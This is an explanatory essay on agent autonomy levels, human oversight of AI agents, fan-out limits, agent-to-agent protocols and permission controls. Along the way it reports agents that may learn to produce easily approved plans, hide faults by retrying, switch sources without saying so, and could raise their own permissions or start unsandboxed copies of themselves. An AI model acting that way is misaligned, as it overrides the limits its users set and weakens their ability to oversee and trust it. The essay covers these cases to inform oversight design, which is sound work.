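In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does. They extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, but a tired supervisor may approve any plan that reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, later agents may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make supervisors even less careful. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, not an observed effect.

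The paper proposes a long list of remedies, and four of them address the argument most directly.

The first is deliberate friction, which makes people think before they approve. A reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. This counters the tendency to agree with whatever answer comes first. But it takes time, and there is some evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

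Another remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic used this technique in its trial with 1,053 testers. If a supervisor misses planted errors, the employer can give them a break, other work or more training. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers could reduce this risk by planting few errors and revealing each one right after the test. But a few errors give only a rough measure. A supervisor who catches 12 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%.

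Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, so that nobody supervises for too long. The drawback is that each new supervisor needs time to learn what the agent has been doing, which follows from Bainbridge's third premise. Rotating between tasks that have natural endings avoids some of these handovers.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the expertise that supervisors need to judge an agent's work. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or spend time in a simulator. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

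Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and expects the user to follow a plan as it unfolds. Agents are also changing too fast for people to settle into good habits.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but say that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. An interface also can't cure the fatigue of a long shift or give a supervisor expertise they lack.
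- **Better-aligned agents won't need supervision.** They reply that nobody has shown this to be achievable, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee it if people prefer agreeable, confident answers to ones that make them think.

The reply about tools is the most convincing, because no screen can fix the problems it describes. The reply about adaptation is weaker, because people might learn to supervise a changing agent by finding out which kinds of mistake to look for, as an editor does with a new writer. Only long-term studies could show whether they do.

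Those studies are mostly missing. Much of the paper's evidence comes from people who used AI for writing or other thinking tasks, not from people who supervised agents. For example, it cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some of its remedies are new and untested. The paper calls for research on how skills decline in different workplaces, audits of whether existing agents support the oversight they assume, and tests of the remedies. One useful experiment would randomly assign some developers to practice regularly without AI, then compare how many planted errors each group catches several months later.

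### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines that one person can keep working, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. The formula is:

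fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The number of agents one person can supervise is the time an agent can work alone, divided by the time it then needs from the person, plus 1. The division gives the number of other agents the person can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 adds the first agent. If a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs five minutes of its user's time, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. If each review takes ten minutes, the number falls to 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.

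Each agent in the first example needs five minutes of the person's time out of every 25, so supervising five agents would leave no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites research in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would keep the person busy 60% of the time and four would do so 80% of the time, so three is a safer number than five.

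Interaction time is also difficult to measure because much of it is thinking. Someone looking at a screen may be working out what an agent has done or thinking about something unrelated. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how many robots people can keep active and use the equation to calculate the interaction time. If agents run for 20 minutes and their user can keep only three going, each interaction must take about ten minutes, even if the typing takes two.

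### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the coding example, an average wait of five minutes reduces the number of agents from five to three, just as doubling the review time did. Some of this waiting is in queues. The five agents would avoid queuing only if they finished five minutes apart, but tasks vary in length, so two agents will often need the user at once. Agents also wait when the user doesn't realise that they need help.

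Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator watched for problems, changed plans and authorised some critical actions, such as firing weapons. When the researchers included waiting time, the predicted number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused more of the waiting than queues did, and it reduced the predicted number by 36% even in a highly automated version where the operator mainly dealt with exceptions.

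If the same reductions applied to the five coding agents, one person could handle about three in the highly automated case and fewer than two in the worst case. The comparison is only illustrative, since most coding tasks can wait more safely than a drone approaching its target. The formula gives an upper limit and doesn't predict how many machines a particular person will manage. It also assumes the machines are alike and work independently. Two coding agents editing the same files would need extra attention to keep their changes from conflicting.

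### Why longer runs may not free the supervisor

As agents improve, they can work alone for longer, but by the formula, one person can supervise more of them only if review time grows more slowly than the length of the run. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two aren't independent. A robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the user more time than the robot saves.

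With AI agents, a longer run usually produces more work to review. Suppose a review takes two minutes, plus 15% of the time the agent has worked. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Length of run | Review time | Agents one person can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5.0 |
| 1 hour | 11 minutes | 6.5 |
| 4 hours | 38 minutes | 7.3 |

Making the run 12 times longer lets one person supervise only about two more agents, and no run length would bring the total to eight. And if an early mistake affects everything after it, the user has to trace it through more steps, so reviewing a four-hour run might take two hours. One person could then supervise only three agents, fewer than with 20-minute runs.

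Neglect time can also seem longer than it is when an agent makes quick progress in the wrong direction. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. It seems effective until it has to turn back. A coding agent that builds quickly on a misunderstood request has the same problem. Its true neglect time ended when it misunderstood the request, but the user may not find out until the review.

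People can always supervise more agents by reviewing each one less carefully. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. These developers can feel distant from the code they have to review, which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix.

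Such shortcuts are often sensible, but they make fan-out look higher than it is. Interaction time should be the time a person needs to bring the work up to an acceptable standard, not just the time they actually spend. A team that wants to know how many agents each member can supervise therefore has to measure missed errors as well as finished tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Employees might also learn to leave reviews open longer without reading more.

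### Interfaces for supervising several agents

The drone simulation used two screens. One showed a map that colored each drone by what it was doing, such as moving to a target or preparing to fire. The other gave details of each drone's status and helped the operator manage upcoming tasks. An interface for several AI agents could have a similar overview, with one line per agent showing its goal, current step and whether it is waiting for the user. Live views of every agent's screen would be less useful, because Tang and colleagues' participants had trouble following even one written plan and one live view at the same time, and each additional agent would add another of both.

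The three causes of delay call for different features.

| Why the agent is waiting | What the interface can do |
|---|---|
| The user is working out what to do | Show the agent's goal, the last result the user approved and what has changed since |
| The user is busy with another agent | Order requests by how much harm a delay would do, and spread out planned checkpoints |
| The user hasn't noticed the problem | Send an alert from software outside the agent, and show how long each agent has gone without attention |

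When several deadlines were close together, the drone operators could ask to postpone one to spread out their work. The simulation almost always granted requests made 15 minutes ahead but never those made at the last moment. Moving one deadline usually changed a drone's later arrival times. An interface for coding agents could likewise warn the user when three reviews are about to fall due together and offer to move one. The warning has to come early enough for the agent to find a good place to stop.

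Software should use alerts sparingly because, as Bainbridge noted, too many flashing lights confuse people. She also pointed out that an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. AI agents can similarly hide a problem by retrying a failed step or finding a way around it. An alert that responds only to a complete failure would come too late, so the software should also flag unusual effort, such as a tenth attempt to install the same program.

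When the user turns to an agent, the interface has to remind them what the agent was doing, and a full trace does this poorly. A short briefing could state the original request, the decisions the user has already made and the one the agent needs now. It should also show the alternatives the agent rejected. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants overlooked the other options on the page, and one asked to see the top three choices before deciding.

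Finally, each agent needs something safe to do if its supervisor doesn't respond. Designers can give a drone a contingency plan, although Cummings and Mitchell expect the mission to suffer if the delays grow. A coding agent waiting for a decision about a live database has better options, such as writing tests or working on a separate copy of the code, provided this doesn't leave its user with much more to review.

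## How agents at different levels communicate with one another

A person can supervise many agents by dealing only with one that coordinates the rest. Most of the agents then have another agent as their user. The five roles that Feng and colleagues describe still apply, but these agents communicate without screens or buttons, so their messages must include whatever an interface would show or collect.

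### The messages each role needs

An operator sends commands and gets back results. When the operator is an agent, its command has to include everything a person would have indicated by opening a file or selecting a paragraph. The result has to distinguish a failure from an empty answer. Otherwise, when a search agent finds no articles because its connection is down, the operator could conclude that none exist and plan its next step badly.

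Collaborators need the most elaborate messages, because both agents can change the same plan. Each step needs an owner and a status, and the plan needs a version number. Suppose two agents are working from version 6 of the plan, and one deletes a step just as the other starts it. Without version numbers, neither can tell that the other was using an outdated copy. The agents also need ways to report progress and obstacles, claim a step, take over work and hand it back.

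A consultant receives questions and sends answers or revisions. Questions to an agent, like questions to a person, should come with options and a default in case nobody answers. Agents can reply in seconds and don't lose their concentration when interrupted, so under Horvitz's rule an agent should question another agent more readily than it would a person. But the agent answering may guess, for example when a specialist asks a coordinator whether the person would prefer recent or complete data. The coordinator should therefore state whether its answer came from the person or from its own judgement.

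An approver needs to know the exact action, its target and how long the permission would last. A request for a password or access key needs separate treatment because every agent that handles the reply could read the secret.

An observer needs a status log and a way to cancel the work. The reply to a cancellation request has to distinguish "request received" from "work ended", or the observer may assume the agent has stopped when it hasn't.

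Researchers worked on these problems long before language models. In the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. FIPA, a standards body for software agents founded in 1996, defined message types such as request, agree, refuse, propose, inform and cancel. From the type, the receiving agent could tell whether the sender wanted something, offered something or was only reporting. Current protocols rely much more on ordinary language.

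### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. Google released it in April 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A.

An agent describes itself in an Agent Card, usually a file at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's name, skills, accepted formats and login requirements, and whether the agent can send live updates. An agent that needs help, called the client, reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent may reply directly to a simple request. For longer work, it opens a task and gives the task an identifier.

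A task starts as "submitted" and then becomes "working". It can pause as "input required" or "authorisation required", and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Once a task has ended, it accepts no further messages. The client can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or register a web address to receive notifications.

| User's role | What the two agents must exchange | What A2A provides |
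|---|---|---|
| Operator | Commands and results | A message, answered directly or through a task |
| Collaborator | An editable plan, ownership of steps, takeover | Progress updates; the plan has to travel as ordinary content |
| Consultant | Questions, answers and revisions | The "input required" state, with the question in a message |
| Approver | Requests for approval and credentials | The "authorisation required" state |
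| Observer | A log and a way to stop the work | Status updates and a cancellation request that may fail |

A2A is weakest at level 2 because it is deliberately designed for agents that are opaque to each other. A client sees a task's states and results but not the other agent's plan, memory or tools. This lets companies connect their agents without revealing how they work, but it also keeps a collaborator from editing the other agent's plan. Two developers could have their agents exchange plans as structured data, but they would have to agree on their own rules for versions and takeovers.

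The two paused states correspond roughly to consultation at level 3 and permission at level 4. But "authorisation required" covers both a missing credential and a destructive action that needs a person's approval, so the client usually has to read the accompanying explanation to tell which applies.

An agent can pause its own task, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to the protocol, lists no operation that lets a client pause the task. The client can send a message asking the agent to wait, but must then rely on the agent to comply, as Summer Yue did when she typed instructions to OpenClaw.

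### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. A server lists its tools, and the agent calls one by name with the required inputs. This call is a typical level 1 message, since the tool does nothing until called. A draft standard at the IETF (2026), the internet's main technical standards body, notes that the tool may also have an agent behind it. The calling agent may not know whether it is using a simple program or delegating to something that makes its own decisions.

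Sometimes a tool needs more information before it can finish. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, the exchange works like this:

1. The agent's software, the client, calls the tool.
2. The server replies that it needs input, and describes what it needs.
3. The client gets the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached.
4. The server returns the result, or asks again if something is still missing.

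In earlier versions, the server sent the client a separate request during the call. In the new design, the server doesn't have to keep track of an unfinished call, because the client can send back the relevant details when it retries.

A request for user input can contain a form or a web link. Forms are limited to simple fields such as text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and lists of choices, so they suit a brief question from a level 3 agent better than a discussion of its plan. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* requires servers to request passwords, access keys and payment details through a link rather than a form, so that the person enters them on a separate page and they never pass through the client.

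The person can accept the request, decline it or dismiss it without choosing. Dismissing is different from declining because someone who closes a window hasn't necessarily refused, so the server may reasonably ask again later. Accepting a link shows only that the person agreed to open it, so the server has to check separately whether they completed the page.

Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Tools* (2026) recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how people and agents should interact. An agent that asks before every call and one that never asks can both use MCP, so a product's support for the protocol doesn't indicate its autonomy level.

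### Paying when the buyer is absent

A payment needs approval that the seller and the bank can check. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, provides this through "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the buyer has authorised. Ghumare explains that payment authorisation runs alongside A2A and is not part of it.

If the buyer is present, the agent puts together a cart and the buyer signs a mandate for those items at that price, which is level 4 approval of a single action. If the buyer will be absent, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as the kind of item, a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without asking again, so it is effectively at level 5 for that purchase.

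A signed cart is evidence that the buyer agreed to a particular purchase, but if the buyer signed only conditions, people can still dispute whether the purchase met them. Suppose a researcher authorises an agent to spend up to $50 on "a complete set of state payroll data", and it pays $45 for a set that leaves out Alaska. Software can check the price limit, but somebody has to interpret "complete". Buyers who plan to be absent should therefore, wherever possible, set conditions that software can check.

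### A request that passes through two agents

Suppose the person in the running example asks a coordinating agent for the report on generative AI and the economy, and the coordinator delegates the employment figures to a data specialist. The specialist finds that the best payroll database requires an access key. With A2A, the sequence could be:

1. The person sends the request, and the coordinator opens task A.
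2. The coordinator reads the specialist's Agent Card and asks it to estimate the effect on employment. The specialist opens task B.
3. The specialist discovers that it needs a key. It changes task B to "authorisation required" and explains why.
4. The coordinator has no key, so it changes task A to "authorisation required" and passes the request to the person.
5. The person enters the key on a secure page that delivers it directly to the specialist.
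6. The specialist resumes task B, and the coordinator resumes task A when it learns of this.
7. The specialist returns its estimate, and the coordinator finishes the report.

The specialist asks only the coordinator, because the coordinator is its user. The person hears about the key only because the coordinator passes the request on, which A2A doesn't require. The coordinator could instead supply a key itself, contact somebody else who has one, or reject the request and tell the specialist to use free data.

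A2A recommends delivering credentials directly to the agent that needs them, since otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. The specialist can then resume as soon as it has the key. The coordinator may not notice, so it has to keep checking task B or subscribe to task B's updates.

#### What context has to travel

The person has never dealt with the specialist, so a request for a database key with no explanation would be puzzling and might look like a scam. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, describes a similar case in which a specialist needs approval to restart a company's payment service. It argues that the approver needs to see both the objective they originally delegated and the specific action that an agent several steps away is trying to take.

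In the research example, the specialist knows what the key opens and the coordinator knows why the person wanted the data, so neither could write a good request alone. The coordinator should add the purpose to the specialist's request without rewriting it, because a summary might omit an important detail, such as that the key also lets its holder edit records.

Agents also have to pass context down the chain. If the person told the coordinator not to use paid sources, the specialist won't know unless the coordinator includes this in its message. A2A has no standard field for naming the operation a client wants, so the specialist has to infer it from the message text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the coordinator declares the actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The specialist could then refuse or question anything outside the declaration. The declaration would have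 to be limited to narrowing what the coordinator was already allowed to request, because otherwise an agent could gain new powers by claiming them.

#### How a cancellation reaches the specialist

Suppose the person cancels the report while the specialist is analysing the payroll data. A cancellation in A2A names a single task, so the person's request applies only to task A, and the coordinator has to send another one for task B. If someone shuts the coordinator down before it does this, the specialist may carry on with work that nobody wants.

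A coordinator that has lost the identifier of task B can request a list of tasks from the same conversation from the specialist. Ghumare points out that before version 1.0 added this feature, a client that lost its identifiers also lost the work. The feature helps after a crash only if the coordinator still has a record of which agents it contacted.

A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. Task B may already have finished, or the specialist may be unable to stop at that stage. The coordinator should therefore wait for a final state before telling the person that everything has stopped, or else report that the specialist's status is uncertain. The key remains valid after the task ends unless its issuer set it to expire or revokes it.

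### Whether a coordinator may approve for the person

The protocols allow a coordinator to answer some requests itself. A2A lets a client fulfil an authorisation request directly, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* has the client collect information "from the user or other sources". But a coordinator that can send an approval may not have the authority to give it. A2A leaves developers to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Under A2A, a task's move to "authorisation required" also doesn't authorise anything by itself.

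Suppose the person lets the coordinator spend up to $50 on data. If a specialist asks to buy a $30 dataset, the coordinator can approve it because the person has already authorized such purchases. If a second specialist then asks for another $30 dataset, the coordinator has to refuse or ask the person, because the two together would cost $60. Each purchase is within the limit on its own, and the specialists might not know about each other. The coordinator also can't approve a free dataset that requires the person's email address, because permission to spend money doesn't include permission to share personal information.

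These cases suggest that the person must have the authority, that they must have passed it to the coordinator, and that the request must fall within the limits of that authority, including limits on the total. An instruction such as "do whatever it takes" doesn't clearly pass on authority for anything consequential. A coordinator that infers consent from it acts like the chatbot that created a draft email without asking Michael and Roesner.

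Even a valid approval from a coordinator protects less than one from the person. The coordinator assigned the work and needs the result, so it has a reason to approve that an independent automated check lacks. It may also share the specialist's misunderstanding of the request, particularly if both run on the same model. Safin and Balta point out that delegating a decision to another agent instead of a person makes the whole system more autonomous and its errors harder to attribute.

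A record of the approval should therefore show who gave it. AGNTCY has sketched a digital permit, which it doesn't yet issue, that names the person, the chain of agents acting for them, the task, the permitted action, the service it affects and an expiry time. A service receiving the permit could check all of these, but not whether the action served the person's original goal, because the goal is in ordinary prose.

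Another option is to contact the person directly. AGNTCY's existing software can hold a tool call and notify the person on their device, showing which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it would use. This stops the coordinator from answering for the person or misdescribing the request. But the notification doesn't include the original goal, which an A2A request could include. AGNTCY wants to connect the two, so that a held tool call would pause the chain of tasks and the person would see the action and the goal together, but nobody has standardised the connection.

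### Systems of agents at the same level

Feng and colleagues expect problems if every agent in a system is at the lowest level of autonomy, or every agent is at the highest. If all are at level 1, they will all wait for an operator to give them work. If all are at level 5, they may communicate so little that the system is hard to steer, debug and audit. Feng and colleagues think a mix of levels, or a group of level 2 agents, is more likely to be useful. They argue for these claims but don't test them.

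Level 1 agents stall if nobody outside the system gives a command, but they needn't once somebody does. A summarising agent could respond to a command by calling a translation agent, which could call a dictionary agent, much as ordinary programs call one another. No agent in such a system is responsible for the long-term plan, so a person has to supply it or the developer has to build it into the program that issues the commands.

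Steering a level 5 agent is a different problem from auditing it. Steering is difficult by definition, because a strict level 5 agent accepts no input while it works. Suppose a coordinator gives a level 5 specialist a four-hour analysis, and the user changes the question after three hours. The coordinator can only let the specialist finish the wrong analysis or stop it and start again, which loses three hours. If the coordinator had divided the work into ten-minute tasks, restarting a task would lose at most ten minutes. Short tasks therefore make level 5 specialists much easier to steer, though the coordinator has to do more of the planning.

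Auditing depends more on the logs agents keep than on how much they communicate. Agents can keep detailed logs without communicating during their work, and constant communication can leave a confusing trail. Auditing is harder when a request crosses several companies' systems, each with its own log. Ghumare recommends labelling log entries with task and conversation identifiers from the start, so that developers can trace a request across agents. Even then, a company may not let outsiders see what its agent did internally.

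Level 5 agents also deal with obstacles without asking. In the research example, a level 5 specialist without an access key might switch to a free database that covers fewer workers. If it doesn't mention the switch in its result, the coordinator has no reason to warn the person.

Experiments give only indirect evidence. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records from several popular multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure, including failing to ask for clarification, withholding useful information and ignoring another agent's input. These findings support the view that sparse or poor communication can cause a system to fail, but the systems used older models, and the study didn't compare autonomy levels.

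More communication doesn't always help, since the agents in Collaborative Gym often communicated poorly even when they worked closely with people. It also becomes harder to manage as the group grows. If ten level 2 agents all collaborate with one another, 45 pairs may need to agree on a plan. A coordinator with nine specialists has only nine links, but every message then depends on the coordinator.

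A direct test would keep the models, tools and tasks the same while varying the specialists' autonomy level. Researchers could change the request halfway through some tasks, hide a necessary credential in others, and measure how often the system recovers and how much work it wastes. Until somebody does this, the preference for mixed levels is a reasonable design guess.

### Autonomy certificates

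A developer who wants to combine agents with different levels of autonomy needs to know each agent's level, including those of agents that other companies built. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The agent's developer stores the certificate with the agent's other published information, where people and other agents can read it.

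An independent body, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would issue the certificate. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, which argue that a system is safe for a particular use. The assisted evaluation could supply some of the evidence for the autonomy case. The body would then run its own private tests and certify the agent if it passes. Otherwise, the developer would have to change the agent or the case.

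The certificate applies only to the agent as tested. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the agent's behavior may change, so the developer has to renew the certificate. For example, moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks that it and its user can divide. Renewal could be quicker for a minor change. But developers often change models and instructions, and even a small change to the instructions can affect when an agent asks for help. The issuing body has to either review many updates or decide which ones are too small to matter.

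Feng and colleagues also want certificates to help developers focus their safety tests. Developers might concentrate on the parts of a level 2 or 3 agent that determine when it asks for feedback, and on the long-term planning of a level 4 or 5 agent. However, a level 4 agent that can earn money with a single click of approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do so alone.

#### When certified agents work together

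The most serious difficulty is that an agent's level may mean little once it joins a system. Suppose a specialist agent has a level 4 certificate because it always asks before spending money, and a company connects it to a coordinator that approves every request automatically. The specialist still behaves as its certificate describes, but no person approves the spending, so for the customer it is at level 5.

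The problem can also start further down the chain, when a level 3 coordinator consults its user carefully about the plan but then gives part of the work to a level 5 specialist that consults nobody. The user has a say in the decision to delegate but not in what the specialist does afterwards.

A system's level of autonomy depends on how its agents connect, so it can't be found by averaging the agents' levels or taking the highest or lowest. A person can approve a specialist agent's action only if the specialist asks for approval and every agent in between passes the request on. If a request has to get through three agents, and each handles it correctly 90% of the time, the person will see about 73% of the requests they should, even though each agent might pass its own test with a 90% threshold. These figures are illustrative and assume the agents fail independently.

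Feng and colleagues' proposal could be read as treating other agents as part of an agent's environment, so that connecting the agent to a new coordinator should invalidate its certificate. This rule would be hard to apply because A2A is designed to let agents find one another as the work requires, so an agent's partners could change from one task to the next.

Certifying whole systems would work better where one company controls all the agents and rarely changes them. For open networks, certifying limits that hold whichever agents are involved would be more useful. For example, a payment service could refuse any purchase without a mandate signed by the person. This limit still works if the coordinator makes a mistake, because the service checks the signature itself, but it covers only that service.

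### Whether protocols carry an autonomy level

None of the three protocols has a standard field for an autonomy level. An Agent Card in A2A lists skills, formats and security requirements, but not how often the agent will ask for help or whether its user can redirect it. MCP describes each tool's name, purpose, inputs and outputs, with optional notes on its behavior. The Agent Payments Protocol comes closest, because its mandates show whether the buyer is present for a purchase. But that information applies to one transaction, and an agent that needs a signature to buy a dataset may do everything else alone.

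Developers could add an autonomy level to A2A without changing the protocol, because an Agent Card can declare extensions. If an agent marks an extension as required, a client must understand it before working with the agent. A number from 1 to 5 would help a coordinator narrow its choice of specialists but would leave out much of what the coordinator needs to know before delegating. A more useful extension would state which actions the agent asks about, whether a person has to answer, whether the agent accepts changes while working, and what it does if nobody replies.

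A coordinator would also need a reason to believe the description. Agent Cards can be digitally signed, which helps a client confirm who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. But a signed card can still contain a false claim, and an agent's developer may gain business by overstating how much human oversight the agent provides. MCP requires clients to treat a tool's notes on its behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Coordinators should treat a self-declared autonomy level the same way, and rely on it for consequential work only if someone they trust has tested it.

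## Choosing the level and changing it during the work

A certificate can state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, but somebody still has to decide how much of that autonomy to use. The right amount can differ between tasks, between actions within a task, and between the start and end of a task. Robotics researchers call an arrangement that allows these changes "adjustable autonomy".

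### Factors for choosing a level

Reversibility usually matters most, because it determines whether people can still fix a mistake they find later. How much harm an error does is a separate factor. A misprint on a birthday card is permanent but trivial, while a wrong price on a shop's website takes seconds to correct but can lose the shop a lot of money before then.

The level of autonomy should depend on how reliably the agent has done the task in question, not on its score on a general test. It should also depend on how many items the agent will handle, since an agent that misjudges one record in a hundred will make about 50 mistakes in a batch of 5,000.

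More expert users can safely let an agent do more between instructions, because they ask for the right thing and notice when they don't get it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user understood the task. A novice's prompt typically set off 5 actions and an expert's 12. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. If the pattern is real, novices need the most protection but are the least able to judge an approval request. Giving their agents fewer tools may protect them better than asking them for more approvals.

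Time pressure is a reason to ask the user fewer questions, but also to trust the answers less, since someone in a hurry may approve anything. It is better to set the limits on the agent's autonomy before time runs short.

Finally, the user may want to do the work themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. More reliable agents won't remove this reason. Another 38% worked without one when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

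Reversibility and the severity of a possible error should set the maximum level of autonomy, and the other factors should determine how far below it to stay. Averaging all the factors would be a mistake, because a reliable agent and an expert user don't make a disastrous action reversible.

### Three actions in one job

Suppose an accountant finishes a project and asks an agent to polish the final report, email it to the client, and delete client records the firm no longer needs.

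| Factor | Editing the draft | Emailing the client | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy, with a saved history | None once the client has read it | None without a backup |
| Cost of an error | A few minutes | Embarrassment, or a breach of confidence | Possibly a breach of the law on keeping records |
| Agent's reliability | High for style, lower for the argument | High for wording, lower for what the client already knows | High for running the command, lower for knowing what the firm still needs |
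| User's expertise | High | High | Perhaps low; a records manager may know better |
| Time pressure | Moderate | High if the client is waiting | Low |
| Value of doing it oneself | High if writing helps to settle the argument | Some, for a personal relationship | None |
| Suitable level | 5, with a review afterwards, or 2 | 4, with a preview of the text, recipient and attachments | 3 to agree which records, then 4 for the final list |

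An agent might move between four levels of autonomy in an hour. Its supervisor might change too, because an accountant shouldn't approve a deletion if only the records manager knows the rules for it.

Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they said they gave agents, while differences between 11 activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. This suggests that many developers have a habitual level, which a product could counter by suggesting a different one for unusual actions. Developers may still adjust the level to the task, since much of the remaining 70% could come from individuals varying it in their own ways, and a category like "testing" covers both harmless and dangerous actions.

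### Changing the action instead of the level

In the accountant's job, the deletion needs close supervision only because it is permanent. Safin and Balta propose six tactics for adjusting an agent in a regulated setting, and three of them change what the agent can do. (The others are checkpoints, escalation and delegation to another agent.)

- **Tool provisioning** gives the agent a tool or withholds it. The agent could have access to read the records but not to delete them.
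- **Tool fencing** restricts a tool that the agent keeps. The email tool could accept only the client's address. The tool itself enforces the limit, so it works whatever the model tries to do.
- **Write staging** puts a draft or pending version between the agent and the official record. The agent could move records to a holding area, and a person could approve the permanent deletion a month later.

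With staging in place, the agent could safely sort the records at level 5, and only the final deletion would need level 4.

Safin and Balta apply the tactics to a public organisation that receives a stream of letters, emails and receipts. An agent summarises each item and emails it to the responsible department. The designers could have included a checkpoint where an expert confirmed every dispatch, but as the classifier that chose the department became more accurate, they left it out and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. The system runs at level 5 for clear cases and level 4 for doubtful ones. This is a sensible way to raise a level, but the paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy or the confidence threshold, so readers can't judge whether the designers removed the checkpoint too early.

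The designers counted on recipients to correct a misdirected item, so they did not stage the emails. That reasoning would fail for the accountant's client, and even inside an organisation it is weaker if the item contains personal data that the wrong department shouldn't see.

Their other example is a system that matches applicants with public funding. An agent turns each program's criteria into rules, and no person approves individual rules. Applicants check the agent's description of their project before the search, and the system shows them any program where their eligibility is unclear. These controls protect against the agent misunderstanding a project, but not against a wrong rule. If a wrong rule marks an eligible applicant as clearly ineligible, the applicant may never learn that the program exists.

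### Who may change the level

The user can change the level by choosing a permission mode, writing rules or moving a slider. When Wu and colleagues piloted their survey, developers found the five user roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a scale from close supervision to independent work. A slider labelled this way would be easier to understand than one marked "consultant" and "approver", but each position should also list what the agent may do.

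An agent can lower its own level of autonomy by stopping to ask, but it shouldn't be able to raise it. Claude Code's automated check blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, because the agent could use them to change its permissions. Standing rules can also let an agent raise its own level. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a settings file at OpenAI that always allowed its coding agent, Codex, to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

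An organisation can set limits that users cannot exceed. Anthropic explains that administrators can disable Claude Code's least restricted modes for everyone. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company limits its own staff, who can let Codex read files or write in approved folders but cannot turn off the sandbox.

These powers work best when the organisation sets a ceiling, the user chooses a level beneath it, and the agent can only lower that level. Claude Code applies the same idea to shared projects. A project's settings file can make sessions start in plan mode, but it can't turn on the modes that remove routine prompts, so a downloaded project can't raise the agent's level by itself.

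Users can also lower the level for one kind of action by saying so. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that if a user types "don't push", the automated check blocks the agent from uploading code until the user lifts the restriction. But the software may lose the message when it condenses a long conversation, which is how Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw failed. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

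### Permission modes in two coding agents

The table matches the main modes of Claude Code with the nearest settings in Codex.

| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal before any changes | Plan | Read-only sandbox |
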